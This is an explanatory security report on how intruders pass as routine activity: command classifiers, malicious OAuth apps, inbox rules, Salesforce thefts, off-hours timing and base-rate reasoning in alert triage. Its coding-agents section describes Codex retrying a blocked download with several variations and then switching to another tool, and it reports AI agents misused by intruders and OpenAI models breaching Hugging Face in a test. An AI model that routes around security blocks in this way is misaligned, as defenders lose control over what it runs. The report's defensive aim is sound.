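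SENTINEL caught nearly all of the malicious commands, but it also flagged 10% of the benign commands that used the same tools. With a stricter threshold on the familiar data, it caught 81.8% of the malicious commands and flagged only 0.1% of the benign ones, but that was a single false alarm among roughly 1,000 benign commands. The 10% rate is probably closer to what an analyst could expect for commands that both administrators and intruders use, though it is based on only five false alarms.

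Many of the test commands resemble one another, so the researchers estimate that the set is worth only about 50 independent examples, and they put the true accuracy between 84.8% and 96.5%. About a quarter of the malicious commands share patterns with examples in the training data, which may have inflated the result. The malicious commands also came from published reports and the benign ones from company logs, so a classifier might rely on differences in how commands are written in the two sources.

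Shoeb and colleagues have not validated SENTINEL on the full logs of a large organization. They expect its unusual-command detector would produce thousands of alerts a day there unless someone adjusted it. SENTINEL's one-hour window would miss an intruder who waits days or weeks between steps, as Volt Typhoon did.

### A classifier in daily use at Google

*Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google uses on its own computers. Loose detection rules first pick out any command that might be an attack, and a classifier then discards most of the false alarms. The researchers had too few real attacks to train on, so they had a language model write 10,000 malicious and 10,000 benign commands for each type of attack.

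The classifiers were tested on a year of Google's investigation tickets, which included harmless commands that closely resembled attacks. Simple models that count short sequences of words did as well as models that try to represent a command's meaning. For some attacks, then, the evidence is in a few words. A reverse shell, for example, is a command that gives someone on another machine control of the computer. A harmless command may also open a network connection, but the reverse shell connects it to an interactive command prompt.

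For living-off-the-land activity, the system starts with about 6 billion recorded events a day. Its rules pass about 2,000 of them to the classifier, which keeps fewer than one. After deduplication, analysts receive about one ticket a week (0.15 a day). They can manage that number, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the system misses. Google sets the classifier's threshold partly to produce a chosen number of tickets, and analysts don't routinely see what falls below it. The researchers also left this detector out of their long-term precision results because it was too new.

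In one comparison, a reverse-shell detector was more accurate when it learned from local investigations. One version never changed after its initial training. Another retrained every day on analysts' verdicts and had done so for 180 days before the comparison began. On a year of commands from Google's logs, the unchanged version found 43 real cases and raised 107 false alarms. The retrained version found the same 43 cases and 10 more, with 30 false alarms.

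This suggests that a classifier brought in from outside may perform much worse until it has learned what is normal there. The experiment covered one type of attack at one company, so the difference may be larger or smaller for other attacks or at other companies. Neither Google's study nor the other two tested a classifier trained at one organization on the logs of another.

Google's artificial training data also shows why a command's text is sometimes not enough to judge it. One command that the language model wrote as a benign example uses msbuild to build a file called MyProject.sln. An intruder could put malicious code in a project file with that name and run the same command. A classifier given only the command must label both cases the same way, however much data it was trained on. Ongun and colleagues recommend adding information about network activity and the chain of programs that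 led to the command. This helps when that information differs between the intruder and the administrator.

### Coding agents change what is normal

In 2026, coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex began to produce much of the behavior that analysts had associated with intruders. These agents use language models to write programs and run commands on developers' computers. *When AI agents look like attackers*, from the security company Sophos, describes seven days in June 2026 when the agents set off detection rules that the company had written to catch attackers.

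For each type of action its software blocked, Sophos counted the computers affected. Attempts to reach stored credentials made up 56.2% of the total, and suspicious ways of running code another 28.8%. The most commonly triggered credential rule detects programs that decrypt passwords and other data saved in a browser. Claude Code triggered it while using an add-on that controls a browser for the user. Sophos considers this activity almost certainly harmless but still thinks blocking it was right.

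In another case, Codex tried to use certutil to download a Python installer from Python's official website, and Sophos blocked the command. One second later, Codex tried again with a different destination for the file. About ten minutes after that, it tried several more variations and then switched to bitsadmin, which Sophos also blocked. Analysts have long treated this kind of persistence as a sign of a live intruder, because a simple script doesn't look for another tool when its first one fails.

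Sophos could not explain everything it saw. For example, Cursor tried to write a script into the folder of programs that start when the user logs in, and Sophos could not confirm what the script was for. The percentages cover only activity that came from coding agents, so they don't show what share of all alerts the agents cause. Sophos describes the change as small so far and its week of data as a first look.

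A separate review of a year of Sophos cases gives some idea of how often analysts face this problem. Of the 86 cases tagged as involving AI, 34 were real attacks, 25 were harmless developer tools that had triggered detection rules, and 27 mentioned AI only incidentally. Somebody had already opened and tagged these cases, so the proportions among raw alerts could be very different.

### Intruders who use coding agents

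An analyst can't dismiss an alert just because a coding agent ran the command. According to Help Net Security, Elastic's threat report describes an intruder who connected to a Windows computer and used its copy of Claude Code to prepare tools and open a hidden connection to an outside server. On a Mac, somebody used the ChatGPT desktop application to run commands that read an internal document about the company's infrastructure and then the user's saved passwords. These incidents don't show how common such attacks are, or that either application has a flaw, since the attacker already had access in both cases.

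An Elastic manager quoted in ap Verlag's *Angreifer missbrauchen vertrauenswürdige KI- und IT-Tools für Attacken gegen Unternehmen* says intruders have used trusted software for decades. Coding agents make the problem harder because they normally run many different commands. According to DQ Channels, security teams that block every unusual action will have too many alerts, while those that trust approved tools may miss attacks.

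Commands that run seconds apart suggest that software is issuing them, but their timing doesn't show whether the purpose is hostile. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking abilities. DQ Channels reports that Elastic's analysis found repeated commands only seconds apart. Codex's harmless attempts to download Python were sometimes just as close together.

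Companies can reduce the false alarms by making exceptions for known agents. The Hacker News suggests limiting some rules according to the program that started the command, the folder the command works in, or the reputation of the site it downloads from. Exempting everything that Claude Code starts would have the same weakness as the broad PsExec exceptions that CISA found, and would hide the Windows intruder in Elastic's report. A narrower exception for downloads from Python's official site would have allowed Codex's installer and little else.

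Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach* recommends against trusting everything an agent starts and advises defenders to focus on results, such as access to credentials, connections to unusual destinations, and programs set to start again later. In one example, a developer's Mac where Claude Code was in use had already produced many noisy alerts related to AI tools. Investigators began separately from a suspicious domain and from a group of related alerts, and found that both belonged to one sequence in which software sent out credentials and set itself to start automatically.

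## How do intruders pass as ordinary apps, accounts and mailbox settings in the cloud?

An intruder who steals a password or a login session can often read a company's mail and copy its customer records without running anything on the company's computers. This happens in cloud services such as Microsoft 365, so EDR software records little of it. Analysts rely instead on the provider's audit log, a list of who or what changed settings and opened data. The intruder's apps, accounts and mailbox rules appear in that log among the many that employees have set up.

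### How an app gets access to company data

Many cloud apps use OAuth, an open standard that lets people give an app access to their data without giving it their password. In Microsoft's cloud, each organization has a tenant, which holds its users, data and settings. A service called Entra ID signs users in and keeps track of what each app may do. Suppose an employee wants an app to sort her email:

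1. The developer has already registered the app in the developer's own tenant and chosen its name, its logo and a reply URL, the web address to which Microsoft will send the result.
2. The employee follows a link to the app and signs in on Microsoft's page.
3. Microsoft shows her a consent prompt, which lists the permissions the app wants, and she clicks "Accept".
4. Entra ID creates a service principal in her company's tenant. This is the identity under which an application, rather than a person, acts there.
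5. The app receives tokens, pieces of data that it presents with each request in place of a password. If the permissions include one called offline_access, the app can keep getting new tokens while she is away.

Wiz's *Would You Click 'Accept'?* describes an attack that follows the same steps, except that the intruder registered the app and emailed the link. The sign-in page is genuine, and the employee completes any multifactor check herself.

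How much an app can reach depends on its type of permission. According to Microsoft, an app with delegated permissions acts on behalf of a user, and users can consent for their own data. An app with application permissions acts without a user. For example, the application permission Files.Read.All lets an app read any file in the tenant, so only an administrator can grant it.

Changing the employee's password may not end the access, because the app doesn't use her password. In *Beyond credentials*, researchers at the email security company Proofpoint demonstrate this with a tool they wrote. Starting from a compromised account, the tool registered an app, gave it permission to read mail, and created a client secret (the app's own password) that was valid for two years. After the researchers changed the user's password, the secret and some of the tokens still worked, and the app kept reading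 the mailbox. To end such access, somebody has to revoke the secret and the tokens and delete the app.

The log of an intruder's app also looks much like the log of a legitimate integration. Both show an app with a valid token making requests that its permissions allow, perhaps at three in the morning with nobody signed in, so a rule that flags strange user logins won't detect the intruder's app.

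### Apps named after known products

Wiz, a cloud security company, found apps from 2019 that imitated Microsoft products, some with look-alike Cyrillic letters in their names and one with a zero in place of the letter O. The apps with Cyrillic letters were in use at more than 50 organizations. By 2025, intruders had mostly switched to imitating other vendors' products. One campaign that year used 19 apps with normally spelled names such as Adobe and DocuSign.

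*OAuth Apps in Azure*, by two of the company's researchers, Dorfman and Federovsky, shows the records of a real DocuSign app and a fake one.

| Field | Genuine app | Fake app |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Docusign for Outlook | Docusign |
| Verified publisher | Docusign | None |
| Homepage | DocuSign's website | None |
| Reply URL | A DocuSign address | A page on ClickFunnels, a website-building service |
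| Owner | Docusign | A company with an unrelated name |
| Creation date | January 1, 1970 | January 1, 1970 |

The missing homepage is weak evidence because an intruder can enter DocuSign's real one. The reply URL is harder to fake, since the tokens have to reach the intruder. The creation date is useless in both records because many computer systems count time from January 1, 1970, and show that date when the real one is missing. To estimate the app's age, an analyst may have only the date when somebody in the company consented to it.

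When someone first consents to an app, the audit log records two entries, "Add service principal" and "Consent to application", which share a correlation ID. Graeber's *ChatGPT in your inbox?*, written for the security company Red Canary, examines one such pair. A test user who was not an administrator had allowed an app called ChatGPT to read her email. The app owner's ID belonged neither to the user's organization nor to Microsoft, so the app came from a third party. It was OpenAI's genuine app, so the innocent explanation, that an employee wanted an AI assistant to help with her mail, was correct.

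An intruder could copy the app's name but not its application ID, which is unique worldwide, so a "ChatGPT" app with an ID other than OpenAI's would be suspicious. Even if the ID is right, an investigator can't tell from the log entries whether the user meant to consent or whether her company allows the app. Graeber lists both as questions for the investigator.

Intruders sometimes use apps from verified publishers. *Understanding OAuth application attacks and defenses*, by Brook, Walston and Koll, describes a malicious app whose publisher had Microsoft's blue checkmark. For 90 days the app did nothing openly harmful while it used its access to study an employee's mail. It then sent her colleagues phishing emails in a style familiar to them, which compromised several accounts. Red Canary infers that the employee installed the app through an email promoting an AI tool, but it can't confirm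 this because it began working for the organization only after the app had arrived.

Apps that request few permissions can also be malicious. Szarf (2026), in *The Long-Lived Risk of Malicious OAuth Applications*, reports fake Adobe and DocuSign apps that asked for little more than the user's identity and were meant to send the user to a page that steals passwords. Proofpoint's *Microsoft OAuth App Impersonation Campaign Leads to MFA Phishing* describes similar apps, some of which imitated software used in a particular industry.

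Szarf, who works for the data security company Cyera, also found malicious apps that had stayed in customers' tenants for years. One app, from a phishing campaign documented in 2020, was still enabled. Together with a companion app, it had access to more than a million sensitive records. An app may therefore have been in a tenant for years only because nobody has reviewed it.

### Legitimate apps that look just as odd

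On a computer, an analyst can examine a suspicious program's file, hash and signature. A cloud app's code runs on its developer's servers, so the analyst has no file to inspect. The application ID is the nearest substitute for a hash, but analysts can use it to recognize only apps that someone has already identified.

Analysts also have less history to compare an app's behavior against. A newly installed app has none, and the record of an older app's installation may be gone. Microsoft Defender's search tool, for instance, covers at most the last 30 days of raw data. Brook and colleagues recommend looking for dormant apps that suddenly start sending email or opening files, but an analyst can do this only with records from the dormant period.

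Many harmless apps share the features that analysts look for in malicious ones. Huntress' *Never Just One Termite* advises looking for apps called "Test", apps named after a user, and reply URLs that point to port 7823 on the user's own computer. Developers use such names and addresses in ordinary testing. The genuine ChatGPT app in Graeber's example also has a reply URL on the user's own computer, but on a different port.

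In 2024, Huntress, a security company, examined the apps in more than 8,000 tenants, looking first for five legitimate apps that intruders often use. Huntress says its list has included the email program eM Client and the file-copying tool Rclone. About 10% of the tenants had at least one of the five. The average false-positive rate across about 1,500 reports of these apps was 1.8%, so among Huntress's customers the presence of a legitimate app was strong evidence of an intrusion. Finding eM Client would be weak evidence at a company that had chosen it for its staff.

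Another app on the list, PerfectData Software, can read a user's whole mailbox. Huntress tags it in its public catalogue as both a backup tool and a means of stealing data. Installing it creates the same consent entry for either use. The number of users may help analysts tell the two apart, since a company that buys a backup product will probably install it for more than one mailbox.

Apps that intruders had built themselves were harder to find because no two were alike. Huntress searched for apps with powerful permissions that fewer than 1% of tenants had and a single user had authorized. Its analysts confirmed more than 500 malicious apps, some years old. Huntress doesn't say how many harmless apps met the same criteria. An app that a company writes for itself is always rare by this measure, like an administrator's own script.

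Graeber's suggested detection rule ignores a company's internal apps, which greatly reduces the number of alerts. But an intruder with a stolen account may be able to register an app inside the victim's tenant, which the rule would miss, and Proofpoint warns that companies trust such apps by default. The rule would also miss apps that an administrator approved or that were already in the tenant.

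Wiz and Szarf have used AI models to sort through apps. Szarf gave a language model only the apps' names, and it picked out several with Cyrillic letters that had gone unnoticed since 2019. Wiz's model checks whether an app's details are consistent, for example whether the reply URL matches the claimed service. Neither reports an error rate, so their results don't show how often a model would accept a well-prepared fake.

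### New credentials for an existing app

An intruder can take over an app that the company already trusts instead of registering a new one. An intruder who controls an account that manages the app can add another client secret or certificate to it, then sign in as the app from anywhere. The app's name, publisher, age and number of users don't change.

Splunk advises analysts to look for the log entry "Update application – Certificates and secrets management", which records changes to an app's credentials. Administrators also create this entry when they replace a secret that is about to expire. Routine replacement is a less likely explanation if an unexpected person made the change, the old secret was not due for replacement, or the app behaves differently afterward. Microsoft has an alert for apps that make many more mailbox requests within a few days of a credential update.

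Microsoft has seen an intruder use an employee's stolen login session to add credentials to an app. In related email phishing cases, it counted around 17,000 apps that an intruder had created in different tenants through compromised accounts.

Midnight Blizzard (also known as APT29), the Russian intelligence group that investigators blamed for the SolarWinds backdoor, used apps to attack Microsoft. Microsoft (2024) disclosed that the intrusion began in late November 2023 and that its security team detected it on January 12, 2024. The group guessed the password of an old test account that had no multifactor authentication, trying only a few passwords on a limited number of accounts to avoid notice.

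According to Microsoft's (2024) guidance for other defenders, the group then found and took over an old test app that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. Microsoft doesn't explain how, but Splunk reasons that the group must have added a credential. The group then created more apps and a new user account to consent to them. Finally, it used the test app to give the new apps the full_access_as_app role, which allows access to mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service.

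| Activity | Innocent reading | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| An old test app is active | Somebody is still using it | A test app has little reason to hold high privileges over corporate systems |
| New apps appear | Developers register apps all the time | The account that consented to them was new as well |
| The apps receive access to mailboxes | Archiving and customer-management products need it | The permission came from a test app |
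| The apps read employees' mail | An archiving product does the same | The requests came through home internet connections |

The last row is less helpful than it looks. The group sent its traffic through a large, changing set of home connections that ordinary people also use, so a list of known bad addresses did little to expose it. Microsoft found the intrusion by comparing requests to its mail system with what it already knew about the group. Few companies have that knowledge, and Microsoft still needed around seven weeks to find the intrusion.

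### Accounts and mailbox rules

Many organizations have service accounts, which software uses to sign in, with names such as "svc-backup". An intruder who creates an account with a similar name leaves an "Add user" entry in the log, as an administrator setting up a new backup product would. The analyst can check who created the account and what it did next. Backup software has to read data, but it has no obvious reason to approve apps. Microsoft does not give the name of the account that Midnight Blizzard created to approve apps, but that purpose would have looked odd under any service-account name.

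Intruders also use inbox rules, which automatically move, delete or forward certain messages. Suppose an intruder sends false invoices from an employee's account. Replies that question the invoices would alert the employee, so the intruder adds a rule that marks any message containing "invoice" as read and moves it to the RSS Feeds folder, which few people open. The intruder might name the rule with a single period or an ordinary word such as "Archive".

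In Exchange Online, creating an inbox rule can appear in the log as "New-InboxRule". Most such rules are probably harmless, and usually an employee is just sorting newsletters. The rule's contents are more informative than its name. An employee who handles invoices wants to see replies about them, so a rule that hides those replies makes little sense. The IP address used to create the rule, and any unfamiliar login shortly before, may show whether an intruder created it.

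Proofpoint describes an account takeover in which the intruder used both mailbox rules and an app. The intruder probably stole the login through a phishing page that relayed the victim's sign-in to Microsoft. The intruder then connected through American VPN addresses, created malicious mailbox rules, registered an internal app called "test", and added a secret that let the app keep reading the mailbox. After about four days, the user's password changed. Failed logins from a residential IP address in Nigeria followed, which suggests that the intruder no longer had the current password. The app remained active.

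One account registered an app called "test" and created mailbox rules soon after a suspicious login. Either action could be innocent on its own, since a developer might register a test app and anyone might make a mailbox rule, but the combination and timing suggested otherwise. An analyst who only deleted the rules and reset the password would have left the app in place.

An intruder with administrator rights can change mail handling for the whole organization. Slides from the 2024 SecTor security conference describe an intruder who created an app with rights to manage Exchange. The intruder used it to add connectors and transport rules, which control how mail enters and moves through an organization, so that spam would get past the filters. Administrators make similar exceptions for legitimate newsletter services, so an analyst has to find out whose mail the exception lets in.

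### The Salesforce data thefts

In 2025, intruders posing as IT support phoned employees and persuaded them to approve a data-export app. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes how the callers targeted companies that keep customer records in Salesforce, an online service. They directed employees to Salesforce's page for connecting apps and had them enter a code, which connected the intruders' copy of Data Loader, Salesforce's tool for importing and exporting large amounts of data. In some cases, the intruders had modified their copy. The FBI notes that an administrator or another user with sufficient privileges has to approve such a connection.

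Some callers had renamed the app "My Ticket Portal" to fit their story about IT support. If an analyst had seen that name in the log and phoned the employee, the employee might well have said that IT had asked for it. The IT department could have said it had made no such call. The app's behavior also didn't match its name, because a ticket portal has no need to copy entire tables of customer records.

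In one theft, the intruder copied data in small portions and had about 10% of it when the company noticed and cut off access. In another, the intruder ran small test queries first, then quickly copied whole tables. By June 2025 the campaign had reached about 20 organizations, Google told The Hacker News (2025). That month the intruders also got into one of Google's Salesforce systems and took mostly public business contact details before Google stopped them. The group later replaced Data Loader with its own scripts and registered its apps through compromised accounts at unrelated organizations, which made the apps' origin harder to trace.

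Later thefts did not require a phone call to the victim. Microsoft (2026) reports that in August 2025 intruders used credentials stolen from Salesloft Drift, a product that many companies had connected to Salesforce, to get into those companies' data. The same thing happened in November 2025 through apps published by Gainsight, and in June 2026 through the market intelligence company Klue.

In these cases the app was genuine, and the customer had knowingly approved it. Its publisher, age, permissions and number of users were all as expected. Microsoft writes that the activity often appeared indistinguishable from normal use of the integration, and that it produced none of the usual login anomalies.

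The remaining evidence was the app's behavior. Microsoft's new alerts flag a connected app that starts working from a new internet address or reads types of record it has not used before. A vendor could also trigger these alerts by moving to another hosting company or adding a feature. Microsoft also published internet addresses connected with the thefts so that other companies could search for them, then withdrew two after finding they belonged to a researcher studying the attacks.

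## Does acting during working hours or change windows hide an intruder?

Some detection software scores the same action differently depending on the hour, and some organizations hold back notifications while administrators do planned work. An intruder who knows this can choose a time when an action attracts less attention.

Acting during working hours or a change window hides an intruder only from checks that use the time of the activity. In the running example, the rule for remotely created tasks matches at 22:10 and would also match at 10:10.

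### How the hour affects an alert

The simplest time-based check is an off-hours rule, which raises an alert when somebody uses a sensitive tool outside fixed hours. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested such rules in a simulated 200-person company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. The basic version flags anyone who uses the company's server-control tools at night. A better version exempts engineers who are on call.

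When Canale removed the on-call schedule from a set of tuned rules, the rules produced 76 false alarms a day instead of 67 and caught about as many attacks. The exception for on-call engineers therefore saves analysts some work, but it also lets an intruder who has stolen the on-call engineer's account use the same tools at any hour without triggering the rule.

Alerts based on fixed hours work poorly for people who work shifts or do regular evening maintenance. A per-user baseline records when each account is normally active, and Canale's version flags activity at an hour when that person has almost never been active. A login at 22:10 would be unusual for an administrator who works days but normal for one who patches servers every Tuesday evening. Microsoft recommends this general kind of behavioral monitoring against Volt Typhoon.

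An intruder can also evade a baseline check by acting during the account's usual hours. For a service account that runs jobs day and night, no hour is unusual. If the baseline keeps updating, as Canale's does, an intruder who returns at the same odd hour often enough may make that hour part of the baseline.

An unusual hour is weak evidence, so some systems only add it to other evidence. One of Canale's systems keeps a risk score *r* between 0 and 1 for each account or computer. Each new suspicious signal has a weight *w* and raises the score to

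1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*).

The system normally raises an alert when the score reaches 0.7 and at least two signals contributed to it. Suppose a new scheduled task and an unusual hour each have a weight of 0.5. At night the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, enough for an alert. At ten in the morning only the task counts, so the score is 0.5 and the system raises no alert. The score also halves every six hours, so an intruder can keep it low by waiting between steps.

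Acting during working hours can also make an intruder easier to catch, because the account's owner is probably at work and may notice something odd, such as a password that has stopped working. The logs may show the owner in the office while a second session comes from somewhere else. An analyst can also phone the owner and get an answer within minutes, which is harder at night.

### Alert suppression during maintenance

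A change window is a period set aside for planned maintenance, when administrators restart servers, install software and create scheduled tasks. These actions can set off detection rules, so some organizations suppress alerts until the work is over.

Elastic's *Maintenance windows* describes how this works in the company's own product, which many security teams use as a SIEM. During a window, the software still generates alerts but sends no notifications. By default, the window applies to every rule in the same workspace, though administrators can narrow it with filters. If the file server in the running example were in such a window from 22:00, the alert on the new task would still appear in the full list of alerts, but an analyst who waits for notifications would miss it.

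ServiceNow, whose software IT departments use to manage changes and outages, describes a default rule that suppresses alerts from a machine while a change to it is open. If nobody closes the change, the suppression presumably continues. ServiceNow also suggests a simpler method, in which an employee requests a window by listing the machines and dates on a form, without a formal change.

ServiceNow's examples concern alerts about faults and outages, so suppressing them need not affect the SOC. But in *How to handle host specific (maintenance) exceptions for SIEM security rules?*, a post on Elastic's forum, a user asks how to exclude computers under maintenance from security alerts. The user had tried to limit a maintenance window to certain computers and certain rules, but neither filter had worked. An administrator in that position might settle for a window that covers far more than the maintenance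 requires.

An analyst can have the same effect without any software by assuming that all activity during the window is maintenance. That assumption is reasonable for planned work, but only the change ticket can show whether a particular task was planned.

### Volt Typhoon and working hours

The best-known statement that intruders keep to working hours is in CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024, advisory AA24-038A). CISA and its partner agencies write that "in some instances" Volt Typhoon "may have abstained" from using stolen credentials outside normal working hours, to avoid alerts on abnormal account activity.

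The agencies hedge this claim twice. They don't say how many instances they mean, and they present the behavior as an example of how the group probably used what it had learned about its victims. A lack of night-time logins could also mean that the group rarely logged in at any hour. According to the same advisory, it did very little on a network once it had working accounts, apart from exploring.

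Other details make the agencies' reading plausible. Before breaking in, the group studied its targets' typical user behavior and their key IT staff. Once inside, it used PowerShell to search Windows event logs for particular users and periods. Such a search could show when an administrator normally works, although the agencies don't say that this was the purpose. Office hours in Washington also fall at night in Beijing, so if the group did keep to American office hours, it probably wasn't for convenience.

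The agencies found signs that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. Its timing may have helped, but so may its use of Windows tools, its targeted deletion of logs and its long periods of inactivity. Their effects can't be separated using the evidence in the advisory.

### Ransomware at night

Ransomware groups tend to act when administrators are away. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) analyzes 661 intrusions that the company's response teams handled between November 2024 and October 2025. It converts times to each victim's local time and describes normal working hours as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Friday.

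Of the 168 hours in a week, 118 fall outside working hours, so about 70% of attacks would happen then even if intruders chose their times at random.

| What Sophos measured | Share of cases | Share expected if timing were random |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware deployed outside business hours | 88.1% | 70% |
| Data taken outside business hours | 78.9% | 70% |
| Attacks that began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m. | 37.1% | 17% |

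The last row comes from a separate set of 321 cases that goes back to January 2023. Attackers clearly prefer nights for ransomware, but the preference is much weaker for data theft, which is only nine points above the random figure. Sophos found no special preference for weekends, with ransomware spread almost evenly over the week and slightly more on Thursdays and Fridays.

The usual explanation is that fewer people are there to intervene. Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026) gives this explanation, and Sophos writes that attackers strike when organizations, at least in theory, aren't looking. Time zones could also contribute, since an intruder several zones away may be working during their own daytime. And if defenders stop more attacks during office hours, before any files are encrypted, fewer daytime attacks will appear in the ransomware statistics.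 Most of the victims (84%) had fewer than 1,000 employees, and companies of that size are probably less likely than large ones to have someone watching alerts at night.

A ransomware group that is ready to encrypt files has little need to look routine. Its victims will find out as soon as their files stop opening, so the group mainly needs to finish before anyone can disconnect the servers. An off-hours rule may well flag the attack, but the alert won't help much if nobody reads it until eight in the morning. When Volt Typhoon logs in during working hours, by contrast, analysts are at work, but the time of the login gives them no reason to look at it.

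The difference fits intruders' broader goals. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), who runs the consulting business of Google's incident response company, Mandiant, describes a divergence between criminal groups that aim for immediate impact and espionage groups that try to stay as long as possible. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), intruders in the espionage cases the company investigated in 2025 went undetected for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days across all its cases. An intruder who plans to stay for months has far more reason to learn an administrator's working hours than one who plans to encrypt everything right away.

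Working at night can serve both of an intruder's aims, because administrators also do much of their maintenance then, as in the running example. Sophos's figures can't show how many night-time attacks also passed for maintenance.

### Little evidence on change windows

Very little is documented about intruders who use change windows, and published cases of an intruder waiting for one seem to be rare, if there are any. CISA's sentence on Volt Typhoon concerns normal working hours. Sophos sorts its cases by hour and weekday, without saying whether the victim had maintenance planned.

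The idea that a change window could hide an intruder therefore rests mostly on how the products work. It is plausible, since companies often announce maintenance to their staff by email, and an intruder who can read one mailbox may know the schedule. Investigators have no particular reason to compare the time of an attack with the victim's maintenance calendar, so they could have missed some cases. But the intruder would have to wait for the scheduled evening and act on the servers under maintenance, while more administrators than usual are logged in and looking at those servers.

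### An experiment with nightly backups

Canale tested a related problem, in which regular night-time work makes data theft harder to recognize. In the simulated company, backups between 01:00 and 04:30 raise backup traffic between data centers to about 30 times its daytime level. Some intruders read whole database tables, and others caused "replication spikes" by copying several times the usual amount of data from one site to another. At first, no detection system with a manageable number of false alarms caught any of these thefts.

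Canale then added baselines for the amount of data. For databases, the software counted the rows each account read from each table in an hour. For copying between sites, it counted the bytes of each type of traffic in each ten-minute period. One version compared each count with the usual count at the same hour of the day, and a simpler version compared it with the usual count across all hours.

| Type of theft | Cases | Found by comparing the same hour | Found by comparing all hours |
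|---|---|---|---|
| Reading whole tables | 25 | 22 | 22 |
| Replication spikes | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 39 | 29 | 24 |

The two versions did equally well on database reads, and the whole difference came from the 14 replication spikes. The simpler version missed 12 of them. It also raised 10 false alarms, all on backup traffic during the backup window, while the hourly version raised none. On its own, the hourly version found 11 of the spikes, but the full system required a second suspicious signal before raising an alert on a moderate spike.

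An example with invented numbers shows why the backups cause both errors. The baselines score a count by how many standard deviations its logarithm lies above the average. Suppose traffic is usually 1 GB per ten minutes, or 30 GB during backups, and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.3 within any one hour. The backups raise the standard deviation over the whole day to about 1.24. An intruder then copies an extra 4 GB in ten minutes.

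| Event | Total traffic | Score against the same hour | Score against all hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft at 15:00 | 5 GB | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary backup at 02:00 | 30 GB | 0 | 2.3 |
| Theft during the backup at 02:00 | 34 GB | 0.4 | 2.4 |

If a detector compares each transfer with traffic from all hours, the ordinary backup looks more suspicious than the afternoon theft. Raising the threshold enough to silence the backup alarms would also silence the alarm for the theft. Comparing each transfer with past traffic from the same hour solves this, because 5 GB is far more than normal for three in the afternoon.

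Canale wrote the new baselines after seeing which thefts the system had missed, so the result shows that they fix a known gap, but they may not work on other attacks. In three longer simulations, with late data and changes in the company's routine, the hourly version found 17 of 27 thefts and the simpler one found 14. The main runs lasted only 36 hours, so each hour of the day occurred at most twice. When the software had too little history for an hour, it used data from other hours, which must have happened often. An hourly baseline might therefore have a larger advantage after months of real data.

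The experiment also doesn't include an intruder who deliberately waits for the backups. The hourly baseline would probably miss one, as the last row of the invented example shows, because 4 GB is little compared with what the backup moves. The stolen data would have to travel as the same type of traffic as the backup. To hide the database reads, the intruder would also need to use the backup account, because those baselines are separate for each account and only the backup account has a history of reading that much at night.

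## When is it correct to accept an innocent explanation?

An analyst who closes an alert on a real attack has made a mistake but may still have reasoned correctly. If nearly all similar alerts are harmless, "harmless" was the best guess. Whether closing the alert was also the best decision depends on how much harm a missed attack could do and how strong the evidence for the innocent explanation was.

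### The base-rate fallacy

In triage, the base rate is the share of all alerts that are real attacks. People often ignore it when they judge how likely something is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains the fallacy with a medical test. The test gives the right result for 99% of people who have a disease and 99% of people who don't, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. In a million people, 99 of the 100 who are ill test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. A person who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

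Axelsson then imagined a small site whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions happen each day and leave ten records each, so 20 of the million records come from intruders. The table shows how many alarms would be real for detectors of different quality. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless activity that sets off an alarm.

| Intrusions detected | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
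|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Missing 30% of the intrusions barely changes how much an analyst can trust an alarm, but a hundredfold rise in the false-alarm rate makes 98 alarms in 100 false, even if the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson applied the same calculation to published detector tests and found that only about one alarm in 10 would have been correct for some detectors, and one in 1,000 for others.

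Axelsson assumed the number of intrusions because real figures were hard to get, and his model treats all intrusions as equally hard to detect. Later measurements are consistent with his argument. The supercomputing center that Yang and colleagues studied received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, according to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026). The 0.01% linked to successful attacks would be roughly 2 to 13 a day. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) writes that the problem remains and that it is still unclear how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

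So an analyst who calls a typical alert benign is nearly always right. But the analyst usually has other evidence about a particular alert, and needs a way to combine it with the base rate.

### Updating the odds

Bayes' rule does this, and it is simplest with odds, meaning the chance of an attack divided by the chance of a benign cause:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

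The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the activity is an attack, divided by the probability of seeing it if the activity is benign. A ratio below 1 favors the innocent explanation, a ratio above 1 favors an attack, and a ratio of 1 favors neither.

In the running example, a scheduled task has a name like that of a backup vendor's updater. Suppose the SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day and 10 are real attacks (all the numbers here are invented). Before the analyst looks at anything else, the odds that this alert is a real attack are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999.

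The analyst first notices that the task's name fits the backup product. Suppose half of benign alerts involve a fitting name, but only 5% of attacks do. The likelihood ratio is then 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1, so the odds of an attack fall to 1 to 9,990, a chance of about 1 in 10,000. But if intruders use such names as often as administrators do, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 1 in 1,000.

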